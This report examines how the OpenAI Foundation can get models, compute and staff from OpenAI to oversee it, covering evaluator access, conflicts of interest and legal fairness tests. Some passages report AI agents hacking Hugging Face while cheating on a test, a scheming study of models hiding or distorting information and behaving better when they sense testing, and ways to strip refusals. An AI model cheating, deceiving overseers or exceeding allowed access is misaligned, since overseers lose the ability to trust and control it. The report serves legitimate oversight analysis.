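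### Where the contract might become public

OpenAI's filings for a share offering could eventually reveal the terms of the Support and Services Agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* lists publication of the registration statement among the steps still to come. The public version would probably describe the agreement, because US rules require companies to disclose significant dealings with large shareholders and to attach their material contracts, though OpenAI could still black out sensitive passages.

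The Foundation's tax return for 2025 is public. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. These figures do not show what free support, if any, the company provided, and it is unconfirmed whether the return's schedules describe the agreement.

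Three schedules are worth checking:

- Schedule R covers related organisations and can include totals for shared staff and facilities.
- Schedule O is for written explanations, so it is the likeliest place for a description of the contract.
- Schedule L deals mainly with insiders, such as directors and businesses they control, and is a less likely place.

Even a carefully prepared return might show little, because charities leave donated services and free use of facilities out of the revenue they report on the form, and the return covers only about nine weeks after the recapitalization.

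California's attorney general has no automatic right to a copy of the Support and Services Agreement. Paragraph 9 requires that the attorney general promptly receive the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendment to it. Paragraph 13 has no equivalent requirement, and changes to the Support and Services Agreement aren't among the events that require 21 days' notice. The Foundation's board could therefore agree to narrow its own access without telling the state. The attorney general could ask about the agreement at the regular meetings that OpenAI promised, or demand it as the supervisor of a charity, but would first need a reason to do so.

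## How can a company give its nonprofit models, research and computing power?

The contract is unpublished, but the company can only carry it out by providing something technical, such as a login, a copy of a file or time on a machine. The options range from a free account to a copy of the model. The best evidence of how well these options work comes from outside safety testers, who have spent several years negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for access.

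### Using a model through an interface

The most basic form of access is the public interface, or API. It is enough for a lot of charitable work, such as summarising medical papers or answering farmers' questions. Each answer uses a little of the company's computing power and hardly puts its secrets at risk.

OpenAI already gives outsiders some of this access. Its Researcher Access Program offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits (prepaid use of the interface), which last twelve months and work only with publicly available models. That would pay for a pilot study, but a hospital network using a model to go through all its patient records would soon run out. The Foundation could ask for larger amounts of credit for its grantees. The company could also raise the limits on how many requests a user can send, which takes more computing power but reveals nothing new.

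Removing refusals is a bigger step. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and often run separate filters as well. For a safety review, the company can switch off the filters or supply a version without the refusal training. This would also help some disease researchers, because an ordinary question about how a virus spreads can trigger a filter. The main danger is misuse, since anyone who stole a login could ask for help with a weapon. The company would therefore want to vet each user, which is practical for a small review team but difficult for hundreds of grantees.

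Access to unreleased versions lets a reviewer find problems before the public does, but only if the version is close to the one customers will get. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, who is now a Foundation director, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC's testing team later became METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the conclusion that ARC would need to test the final version, and train the model further itself, before anyone could judge the risks reliably.

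Testers now get more than that. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give several of them checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. By comparing checkpoints, a tester can find out roughly when a model began to cheat on tasks and look for the cause in its training. An unreleased model costs the company no more to run than a released one of the same size. But competitors could learn from a leak what is coming and how good it is, so companies restrict what testers can publish.

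### Training and inspecting a model

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model by training it on extra examples. A company can offer this as a service in which the charity uploads its examples and uses the adjusted model without holding the weights. A medical charity could fine-tune a model on its own case notes. A safety reviewer could use fine-tuning to check whether a little extra training removes a model's refusals or brings out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

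Sometimes the company trains models for the outside group. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with the testing group Apollo Research. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models may have behaved better partly because they could tell they were being tested.

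Nobody could have run this experiment through a public interface. It took computing power and the time of OpenAI's researchers. A charity that wanted to do something similar would depend on their goodwill or on the Foundation's right to borrow staff. But Apollo didn't need a copy of the weights, so the risk to OpenAI's secrets was modest.

A reviewer may also want to see a model's internal workings. A model calculates millions of intermediate numbers as it processes text, and researchers can search these for patterns associated with deception, for example. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide this text from customers because a rival could use it to train an imitation. The company can reduce that risk by running the reviewer's analysis on its own machines and sharing only the results. Inspecting a model could also help disease research if it showed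 which features of a blood sample led to the model's prediction.

### Weights, code and unpublished research

A company can keep the weights on its own machines and let the charity's researchers work with them directly. The researchers can then run almost any experiment but can't take the model away. The company has to set up a secure workspace and monitor how people use it.

A copy of the weights would give the Foundation much more independence. It could run the model on its own or rented computers without asking the company, which couldn't watch the tests or cut them short. Copying the weights costs next to nothing, but they might represent billions of dollars' worth of work, and the company could never undo a leak. A thief could also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI has accepted this risk for Microsoft, which has a large security operation, and the Foundation would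 have to build similar protection before its request looked reasonable. The problem doesn't arise for open-weight models.

Most grant programmes would gain little from the Foundation holding the model weights if they could already use the models through a good interface. The best argument for handing over the weights is oversight, but even for that, working directly with the models on the company's machines would usually be enough, provided the company couldn't withdraw access during a dispute.

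Research papers and code are easy to share and hard to protect. Researchers who learn a training method take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Training code would rarely help a grantee working on Alzheimer's disease, although unpublished results in biology might. The code matters much more to a safety reviewer, because the way a company rewards a model in training can encourage bad behaviour. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with testers' past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

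But much of what an overseer needs is ordinary documents. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic supplied the unredacted assessment, a draft internal review by one of its own teams, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages left out of the public version. Providing all this takes mostly staff time and little computing power. METR could also tell readers where its conclusions rested on evidence they couldn't see.

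A charity could also copy the ways testers keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and limits on which staff know what. The Foundation especially needs such limits because it constantly deals with universities and research institutes. It could let a few reviewers see the company's code without giving access to the people who run grants.

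### What computing power costs

If the company reserved 1,000 AI chips for the Foundation for a year, so that scientists could train a specialised model of the brain, the grant would amount to 8.76 million chip-hours (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours). Rental prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the grant would be worth about $26.3 million, and each $1 change in the hourly price would change its value by $8.76 million.

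The company's own cost could be much lower, because a rental price also has to cover the provider's profit, sales costs and the hours when nobody rents the chips. As a rough illustration, assume that a chip with its share of the server and building costs $40,000 and lasts five years, that it draws 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using 1,000 chips for a year would then cost $8 million in depreciation and about $1 million in electricity, roughly a third of the rental value. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, so its cost for those chips is the price it negotiated, which probably lies between the two estimates.

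When chips are scarce, lending computing power to the Foundation can cost the company more than the list price. The company can't use the lent chips to serve customers or train its next model, and the lost income might be more than anyone would pay in rent. If the chips would have been idle overnight, lending them costs little more than the electricity.

This matters for "without compensation" because the company will want to put a value on what it gives. It could use the list price to show its generosity and the lost income to argue that a request is unreasonable. Credits raise the same problem, since their face value may be well above what the answers cost to produce. A promise of "$26 million of computing power" would also provide less if the company raised its prices, so the Foundation would do better to ask for a quantity, such as a number of hours on a named type of chip with priority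 over other users.

Computing power is also the easiest of these things for the Foundation to buy elsewhere. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Renting the 1,000 chips for a year at $3 an hour each would cost less than 3 percent of that. Unreleased models and training records are therefore the better things to ask for, because the Foundation can't buy them. Testing a model also takes far less computing power than training one.

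### What embedded evaluators get

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. The investigators therefore needed more time and more people, as well as permission to see the records.

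In September, Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, comes fairly close to this. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing a single chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with the terms CNA reported for METR at Anthropic.

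| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Company hardware, office space and internal systems for six people, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak with and may request redactions |
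| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected released and unreleased models, test results and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
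| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include "IP protection".

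OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Some of OpenAI's terms are better than the criticism suggests. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The Foundation could use similar terms to publish reviews without revealing secrets.

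The agreements weaken any claim by the company that it can't safely show its technology to the Foundation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. If OpenAI can protect the value of its intellectual property while outsiders use these materials, it can presumably do the same with a few reviewers from the nonprofit that controls it. The Foundation is also in a stronger position than the evaluators, who took what OpenAI offered, because its board decides what it reasonably needs.

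As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those practices, and it could ask for the internal messages and open access to employees that the evaluators lack.

It could also hire evaluators itself. Anthropic pays for the work of Faculty, which is owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that has other commercial dealings with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such dealings with the labs they assess. If the Foundation chose and paid the evaluators, the company's managers would lose that source of influence over them. This would only partly solve the problem, because the two boards overlap and most of the Foundation's wealth is in the company's shares.

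### Whether the Foundation's programmes use OpenAI's technology

The Foundation's accounts of its main programmes describe cash grants and contain little about technology from the company. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which covers its fund for local nonprofits, reports a first round of $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 organisations, an average of about $195,000 each, followed by $9.5 million more. The clearest statement about technology is in OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), which told applicants for the fund's 2026 round that the Foundation was "unable to provide free accounts or credits at this time" and that their choice of AI products would not affect its decisions.

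It makes sense to leave the choice of product open, because a charity that steered its grantees towards OpenAI would be finding customers for the company. But the Foundation could offer free credits without requiring anyone to use them. Credits would cost the Foundation almost nothing, and small charities that are new to AI could find them useful. The post doesn't explain why the Foundation couldn't provide them, or mention whether it had asked the company.

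The larger programmes follow the same pattern:

- **Alzheimer's disease.** Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*, announced more than $100 million in grants across six research institutions. The AI tools he describes come from the grantees, such as the protein-design models of a University of Washington institute.
- **AI resilience.** Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reported more than $130 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising. He wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of AI models but doesn't mention any access to OpenAI's.
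- **Health care.** Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, described a $100 million commitment that starts with finding and treating people with hepatitis C in four US states. She offers organisations technical support without naming any company product.

None of these posts mentions free models, credits, data or computing power from the company. This is weak evidence that the company supplied none, because grant announcements wouldn't normally mention arrangements between the Foundation and its subsidiary, especially for office systems or legal help. The omission is better evidence that the Foundation hasn't made OpenAI's technology a visible part of what it offers grantees.

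One programme does use the company's models, through a grant recipient's own partnership with the company. In *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (September 2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts for small farmers. One of the six recipients, Digital Green, will add the forecasts to FarmerChat, an advice app with more than 2.1 million users. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*, written when the app had about a million users, says that FarmerChat runs on fine-tuned OpenAI models, including GPT-4o Mini. The partnership predates the grant, so it doesn't show the Foundation using its right to free access. Digital Green praises the smaller models for cutting its costs, which suggests that it pays for at least some of its use. If so, the Foundation could ask the company to supply the models free for this project, leaving more of the grant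 for reaching farmers.

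## Where do the nonprofit's staff come from, and whom do they answer to?

The Foundation needs people who can request models and records from the company, understand them and decide how to respond. A controlling nonprofit can hire its own staff or temporarily borrow company employees, an arrangement called secondment, in which the company remains their legal employer. It can also ask the company's teams to do a job for it, such as running its payroll or testing a model, while they stay in their usual posts.

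Under the California agreement, the company will provide employees to the Foundation free of charge, which could cover both secondments and services. The contract with the detailed terms is unpublished, so the table shows what employers usually arrange.

| | The Foundation's own hire | Employee on secondment | Service by a company team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Foundation | The company | The company |
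| Company shares | None from the job, though former company staff may still own some | Keeps existing shares and usually goes on earning more | Same as any other company employee |
| Secrets | Bound to the Foundation, and to the company only after signing its terms | Bound to both | Bound to the company, and to the Foundation only if the contract adds this |
| Who can dismiss them | The Foundation | The company; the Foundation can only send them back | The company |

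An employee's shares can be worth more than their salary. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and gave them about $225 million in company shares, or roughly $2 million each, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). That average includes salespeople and policy staff, so researchers probably received more. If a seconded engineer with $2 million in shares recommends delaying a model, and the delay lowers the share price by 5 percent, she loses $100,000. She might still recommend the delay, but a charity choosing how to pay its reviewers wouldn't pay them this way.

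An employee on loan from the company to the nonprofit eventually has to go back. After a six-month loan, her manager may be the person whose launch she delayed, which can affect what she writes even if nobody threatens her. The company may also choose whom to lend, and it could send people who are agreeable or not very busy.

The Foundation can rely on the company for payroll, where the two organisations want the same thing. A company lawyer can also draft the Foundation's grant contracts without much risk, but shouldn't advise it on whether the company has broken the access agreement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

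The Foundation's own employees have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they still have some. Most members of the board they answer to are also directors of the company. Employees who used to work for the company may still own its shares and owe it confidentiality. In its exit papers until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

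### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business but almost no staff of its own. OpenAI's tax return for that year shows $2.68 million of spending on charitable programmes, of which $2.64 million was grants. The remaining $34,000 or so was too little to pay one full-time employee, although the return lists administrative salaries separately.

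On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, who was removed as chair and resigned from the company the same day. Investors had no vote on either removal. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

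More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Taylor became its chair (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, is still on the board.

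The board's votes took effect as its founding documents intended. No court or investor overruled the dismissal, and Altman came back because the directors agreed to his return. But the board couldn't make the researchers stay. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

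The directors could have let everyone leave. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which isn't absurd for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to keep a business alive. But most of the researchers would have resumed their work at a company that no nonprofit controlled, so the board would have lost its influence over the technology as well as its staff.

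If the nonprofit had employed a dozen people of its own, they couldn't have run OpenAI, but they could have helped the directors collect evidence, plan for an interim chief executive and explain the decision. The lack of an explanation clearly mattered, since the employees' letter complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. Staff borrowed from the company would have been little help, because nearly everyone it could have lent had signed the letter.

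The episode is weaker evidence about how employees would react to a board with well-documented evidence of a safety problem. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Some of the 700 might have sided with a board that had shown them a dangerous test result. Any future board that wants to overrule the company's managers still has to consider that employees can leave and that they now own much more valuable shares.

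### The Foundation's hires

The nonprofit remained a small grant-maker after Altman's return. Its 2024 tax return shows $7.67 million in programme spending, all but about $62,000 of it on grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked in January 2026, nearly three months after the recapitalization, what formal grant-making structure the Foundation had.

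The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Taylor named five people:

- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, became head of AI resilience.
- Jacob Trefethen became head of life sciences. He came from the funder Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants.
- Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of global impact, took charge of work with civil society and philanthropy.
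- Robert Kaiden, who had held senior posts at the accounting firm Deloitte and at Twitter, became chief financial officer.
- Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, became director of operations.

Three of the five appointees had worked for OpenAI. Taylor's note doesn't include whether they still hold shares in the company. Altman, who runs the company and sits on the Foundation's board, also announced the appointments on his X account, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. It is normal for a new charity to recruit people its directors know, and Zaremba understands AI models far better than most grant-makers do. These hires suit a charity that gives money away, but they would be a riskier choice for one that has to investigate its founders' company.

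At the same time, the Foundation announced a search for an executive director. The post was still empty in June, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Not For Private Gain found no appointment by September, and the announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's home page at the start of October didn't include one. An appointment might not do much for oversight of the company, because the director's job, as Fortune (2026) described it, is to oversee grant-making. Not For Private Gain wants someone independent with expertise in supervising the company.

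In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than twenty roles. By late November its careers page listed fourteen vacancies, including a head of AI for Alzheimer's, two accountants and a programme officer for "high-burden" diseases. None was for overseeing the company or supporting the Safety and Security Committee.

One of the fourteen advertised jobs, the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, would suit someone able to review OpenAI's own models. The job calls for at least three years' experience in AI safety and a close knowledge of how testers examine advanced models. The advertisement lists a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000 and doesn't mention company shares. But the officer's duties are to find outside researchers and testers and recommend grants to the board, not to review OpenAI's models.

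The advertisement also suggests that the Foundation gives its grantees more than cash. The officer will work with an "AI Resources" team under Lennart Heim, a researcher known for his work on computing power and AI policy, to "route AI resources to safety grantees". The term probably means computing power, access to models, or both. It is unclear whether the company will supply these free or the Foundation will buy them.

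Paul Christiano, the newest person with an oversight role, is a director rather than an employee. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, so he can give the Safety and Security Committee only part of his time.

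Not For Private Gain's September report found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that the committee consists entirely of part-time directors. The November vacancies fit that finding but don't prove that the nonprofit has no such staff, because the company could be lending the committee analysts without announcing it or advertising the roles. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people support the committee and who employs them.

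### A "grantmaking organization"

In his May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, and described it as a "grantmaking organization" and "not a research organization". His description suggests that the lack of oversight staff may be deliberate.

This is a reasonable answer to that question. The Foundation has no obligation to run a laboratory, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the Foundation wasn't designed to do safety research.

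"Grantmaking organization" doesn't describe the whole Foundation, which also appoints the company's directors and can halt its releases. Taylor may have been describing only what the Foundation's employees do. If so, his statement was accurate, but it also confirms the critics' complaint, because it means the Foundation's directors oversee a company of about 4,000 people in their spare time, with no known staff of their own.

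The agreement doesn't require the Foundation to change this. The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, but the Foundation has no explicit duty to employ overseers or ask for any. If the board's chair sees the Foundation as a grant-maker, the Foundation may never ask, and the company could then say it hadn't refused any request.

### Borrowed experts or independent ones

People who build the models know things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as which test results look odd, which internal tool holds the training records and which colleague to ask. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Christiano left OpenAI more than a year before it released ChatGPT. He has evaluated advanced models since, but he would have to learn the company's present systems almost from scratch, while an engineer seconded from the company could start work right away.

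Borrowed staff are also free, but this is a minor advantage because the Foundation can afford independent experts. Ten reviewers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year in base salary, or 0.3 percent of the Foundation's planned $1 billion for the year. Matching the average total pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary, about $3.1 million per person, would raise the cost to $31 million, or about 3 percent. The Foundation would have more difficulty finding such experts than paying them.

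Aviation shows the danger of overseeing a company with staff borrowed from it. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft better than its own officials do. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that Boeing employees acting for the regulator had failed to pass on important safety information.

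The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets inside knowledge of nuclear power plants without borrowing their staff. It stations its own inspectors at each plant, where they work every day and can go almost anywhere. The commission employs and pays the inspectors, and moves them between plants so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Its ethics rules also restrict their ownership of shares in the companies it regulates. The comparison with AI is limited because a reactor changes far less in a year than an AI model does, but frequent change is a reason to keep inspectors on site permanently, so they can learn about each new model as the company develops it.

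Financial auditing shows why it matters who hires an overseer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the power to hire an auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Auditors still depend on the company's employees to produce and explain records, but those employees don't write the auditor's opinion.

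The Foundation could divide the work between a small permanent staff and engineers on loan from OpenAI. The permanent staff would choose what to examine, run or commission the tests, and write the findings for the Safety and Security Committee. The engineers would explain the systems and help to run them. The Foundation should pick the engineers by name, keep them away from projects they worked on, and get a written promise that the company will fix their pay and share awards before the loan begins. These terms would reduce the engineers' conflicts of interest but not remove them, because the engineers would still own shares in OpenAI and want a career there.

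Former employees are a harder case. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that affiliation with OpenAI has led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to act with less integrity. This is one person's judgement and doesn't show how Christiano will behave on the committee. But a rule against hiring anyone with past ties to OpenAI would exclude many of the people who understand the company best. Strict rules can also limit what people do once hired. To avoid a conflict of interest in his government job, Christiano has withdrawn from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

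## What legal tests decide whether the terms are fair to the charity?

The Foundation and the company will keep making deals over staff, models and money, with mostly the same people on both sides. US law has several tests for such deals, and each concerns something different, so a deal can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Source | Question | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable purpose | State charity and trust law | Does the property still serve the charity's stated purpose? | Attorneys general and state courts |
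| Entire fairness | Delaware court decisions and corporate statute | Were both the process and the price fair? | Delaware courts |
| Private benefit | Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code | Do private parties gain more than incidentally? | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority) and federal courts |
| Excess benefit | Section 4958 of the tax code | Did an insider get more from the charity than he or she gave? | The IRS and federal courts |
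| Control of joint ventures | IRS rulings and court decisions under section 501(c)(3) | Can the charity make a business it shares with investors put the charitable purpose first? | The IRS and federal courts |
| Conversion review | State insurance and charity law | Does the public get full value, and is the change good for it? | Insurance regulators and attorneys general |

### Charitable purpose

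A charity that sells its property at a fair price but then stops pursuing its stated purpose has still broken its duty, even if it takes up a different good cause.

Queen of Angels Hospital, a charity in Los Angeles, leased its hospital to a for-profit operator in the 1970s and planned to spend much of the rent on outpatient clinics. A California appeals court ruled in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) that the charity existed to run a hospital and couldn't abandon that purpose to run clinics, however useful they might be.

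OpenAI's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is much broader than running a hospital, so almost any change is easier to defend as a way of pursuing it. But *Not For Private Gain* stressed that building AGI is not itself the mission, so a restructuring that helps the company build AGI faster might still fail the test.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the charity's property was. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the business. It said the nonprofit had transferred other assets in 2019 for fair market value, based on an independent valuation requested by the nonprofit's board, and so had diverted nothing. If the equity is nearly all of the property, the test depends on the price and what the Foundation does with the money. But if the property includes the power to decide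 how AGI is used, giving up some of that power for shares could be a breach even at full price.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, a commentary on the earlier plan for the nonprofit to give up control, argued that the nonprofit should receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control. It also called for a board on which most members had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and for new activities that included monitoring AI companies. The Foundation kept its control, which answers part of this objection, but it lost some powers, such as the sole authority to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

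### Delaware's entire-fairness review

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally defer to the business decisions of directors who are informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest. Judges can set the rule aside when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, or when most of the directors who approved it had a personal stake or depended on someone who did. The people defending the deal must then usually prove that it was entirely fair.

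Delaware's Supreme Court explained what this means in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Fair dealing covers the timing of a deal, who started it, how the parties negotiated it, what they told the directors and how they got approval. Fair price covers the economics. Signal, a conglomerate that owned just over half of UOP, had bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two directors who sat on both boards had used UOP's information in a study which found that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's independent directors never saw the study. The court ruled that the deal wasn't fair, and that people who sit on both boards owe undivided loyalty to both companies. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors have this double duty.

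A charity has no shareholders to approve a deal when its directors have a conflict of interest. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court said that the key was approval by a neutral decision-maker. Since March 2025, Delaware's corporate statute has made such approval easier to get. Informed directors without a stake in a deal can protect it from challenge by approving it in good faith. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors without a stake has to approve or recommend the deal.

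If the company wanted to reduce its free services, the best available evidence of a fair process would be approval by Kolter and Christiano, the only Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board. The other nine wouldn't automatically have a disqualifying conflict, because sitting on both boards isn't the same as having a financial stake, but any who owned shares in the company would be hard to defend as neutral.

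### Federal limits on private gain

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts charities from income tax, lets a charity benefit private parties only incidentally. A charity hospital can pay its surgeons well because it can't treat patients without them. OpenAI defended its employees' financial interests the same way, arguing that it couldn't attract and keep the people it needed without letting them share in its success.

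The IRS's main penalty used to be revoking the charity's exemption, which hurt the charity more than the people who had taken its money. In 1996 Congress added section 4958, which taxes the insiders instead. An insider here is anyone with substantial influence over the charity, including every voting director, as well as close relatives of such people and businesses in which they hold more than 35 percent.

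If a charity pays one of its directors $500,000 for software worth $300,000, the excess benefit is $200,000. The director owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $50,000, and must also return the $200,000 with interest. If he doesn't return it in time, he owes a further tax of 200 percent, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the purchase can owe a smaller tax.

A charity can protect such a deal in advance by taking three steps, after which the IRS presumes that the price is reasonable:

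1. People with no conflict of interest approve the deal before it happens.
2. They first obtain data on comparable deals, such as independent appraisals or the pay for similar jobs elsewhere.
3. They record the reasons for their decision at the time.

The IRS can still overturn the presumption, but it needs evidence that the comparison was poor. The three steps create a presumption only about the price, so a charity could follow them all and still buy software it had no use for.

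Valuation can decide the case. Tax Notes' *Founders of Health Care Facility Subject to Excise Tax for Intermediate Sanctions* reproduces a decision about the Caracci family, whose tax-exempt home-nursing agencies transferred their assets to companies the family owned. The US Tax Court imposed the excise tax, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2006 because it rejected the valuation on which the tax was based.

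Section 4958 may also apply to what OpenAI's company pays Foundation directors such as Altman. Under the tax regulations, a benefit from a business that a charity controls can count as a benefit from the charity, and control of a corporation means owning more than half its stock by vote or value. The Foundation owns far less than half the stock by value but appoints all the company's directors, so it probably controls the company for this purpose, though the IRS would have to decide how to count its special shares.

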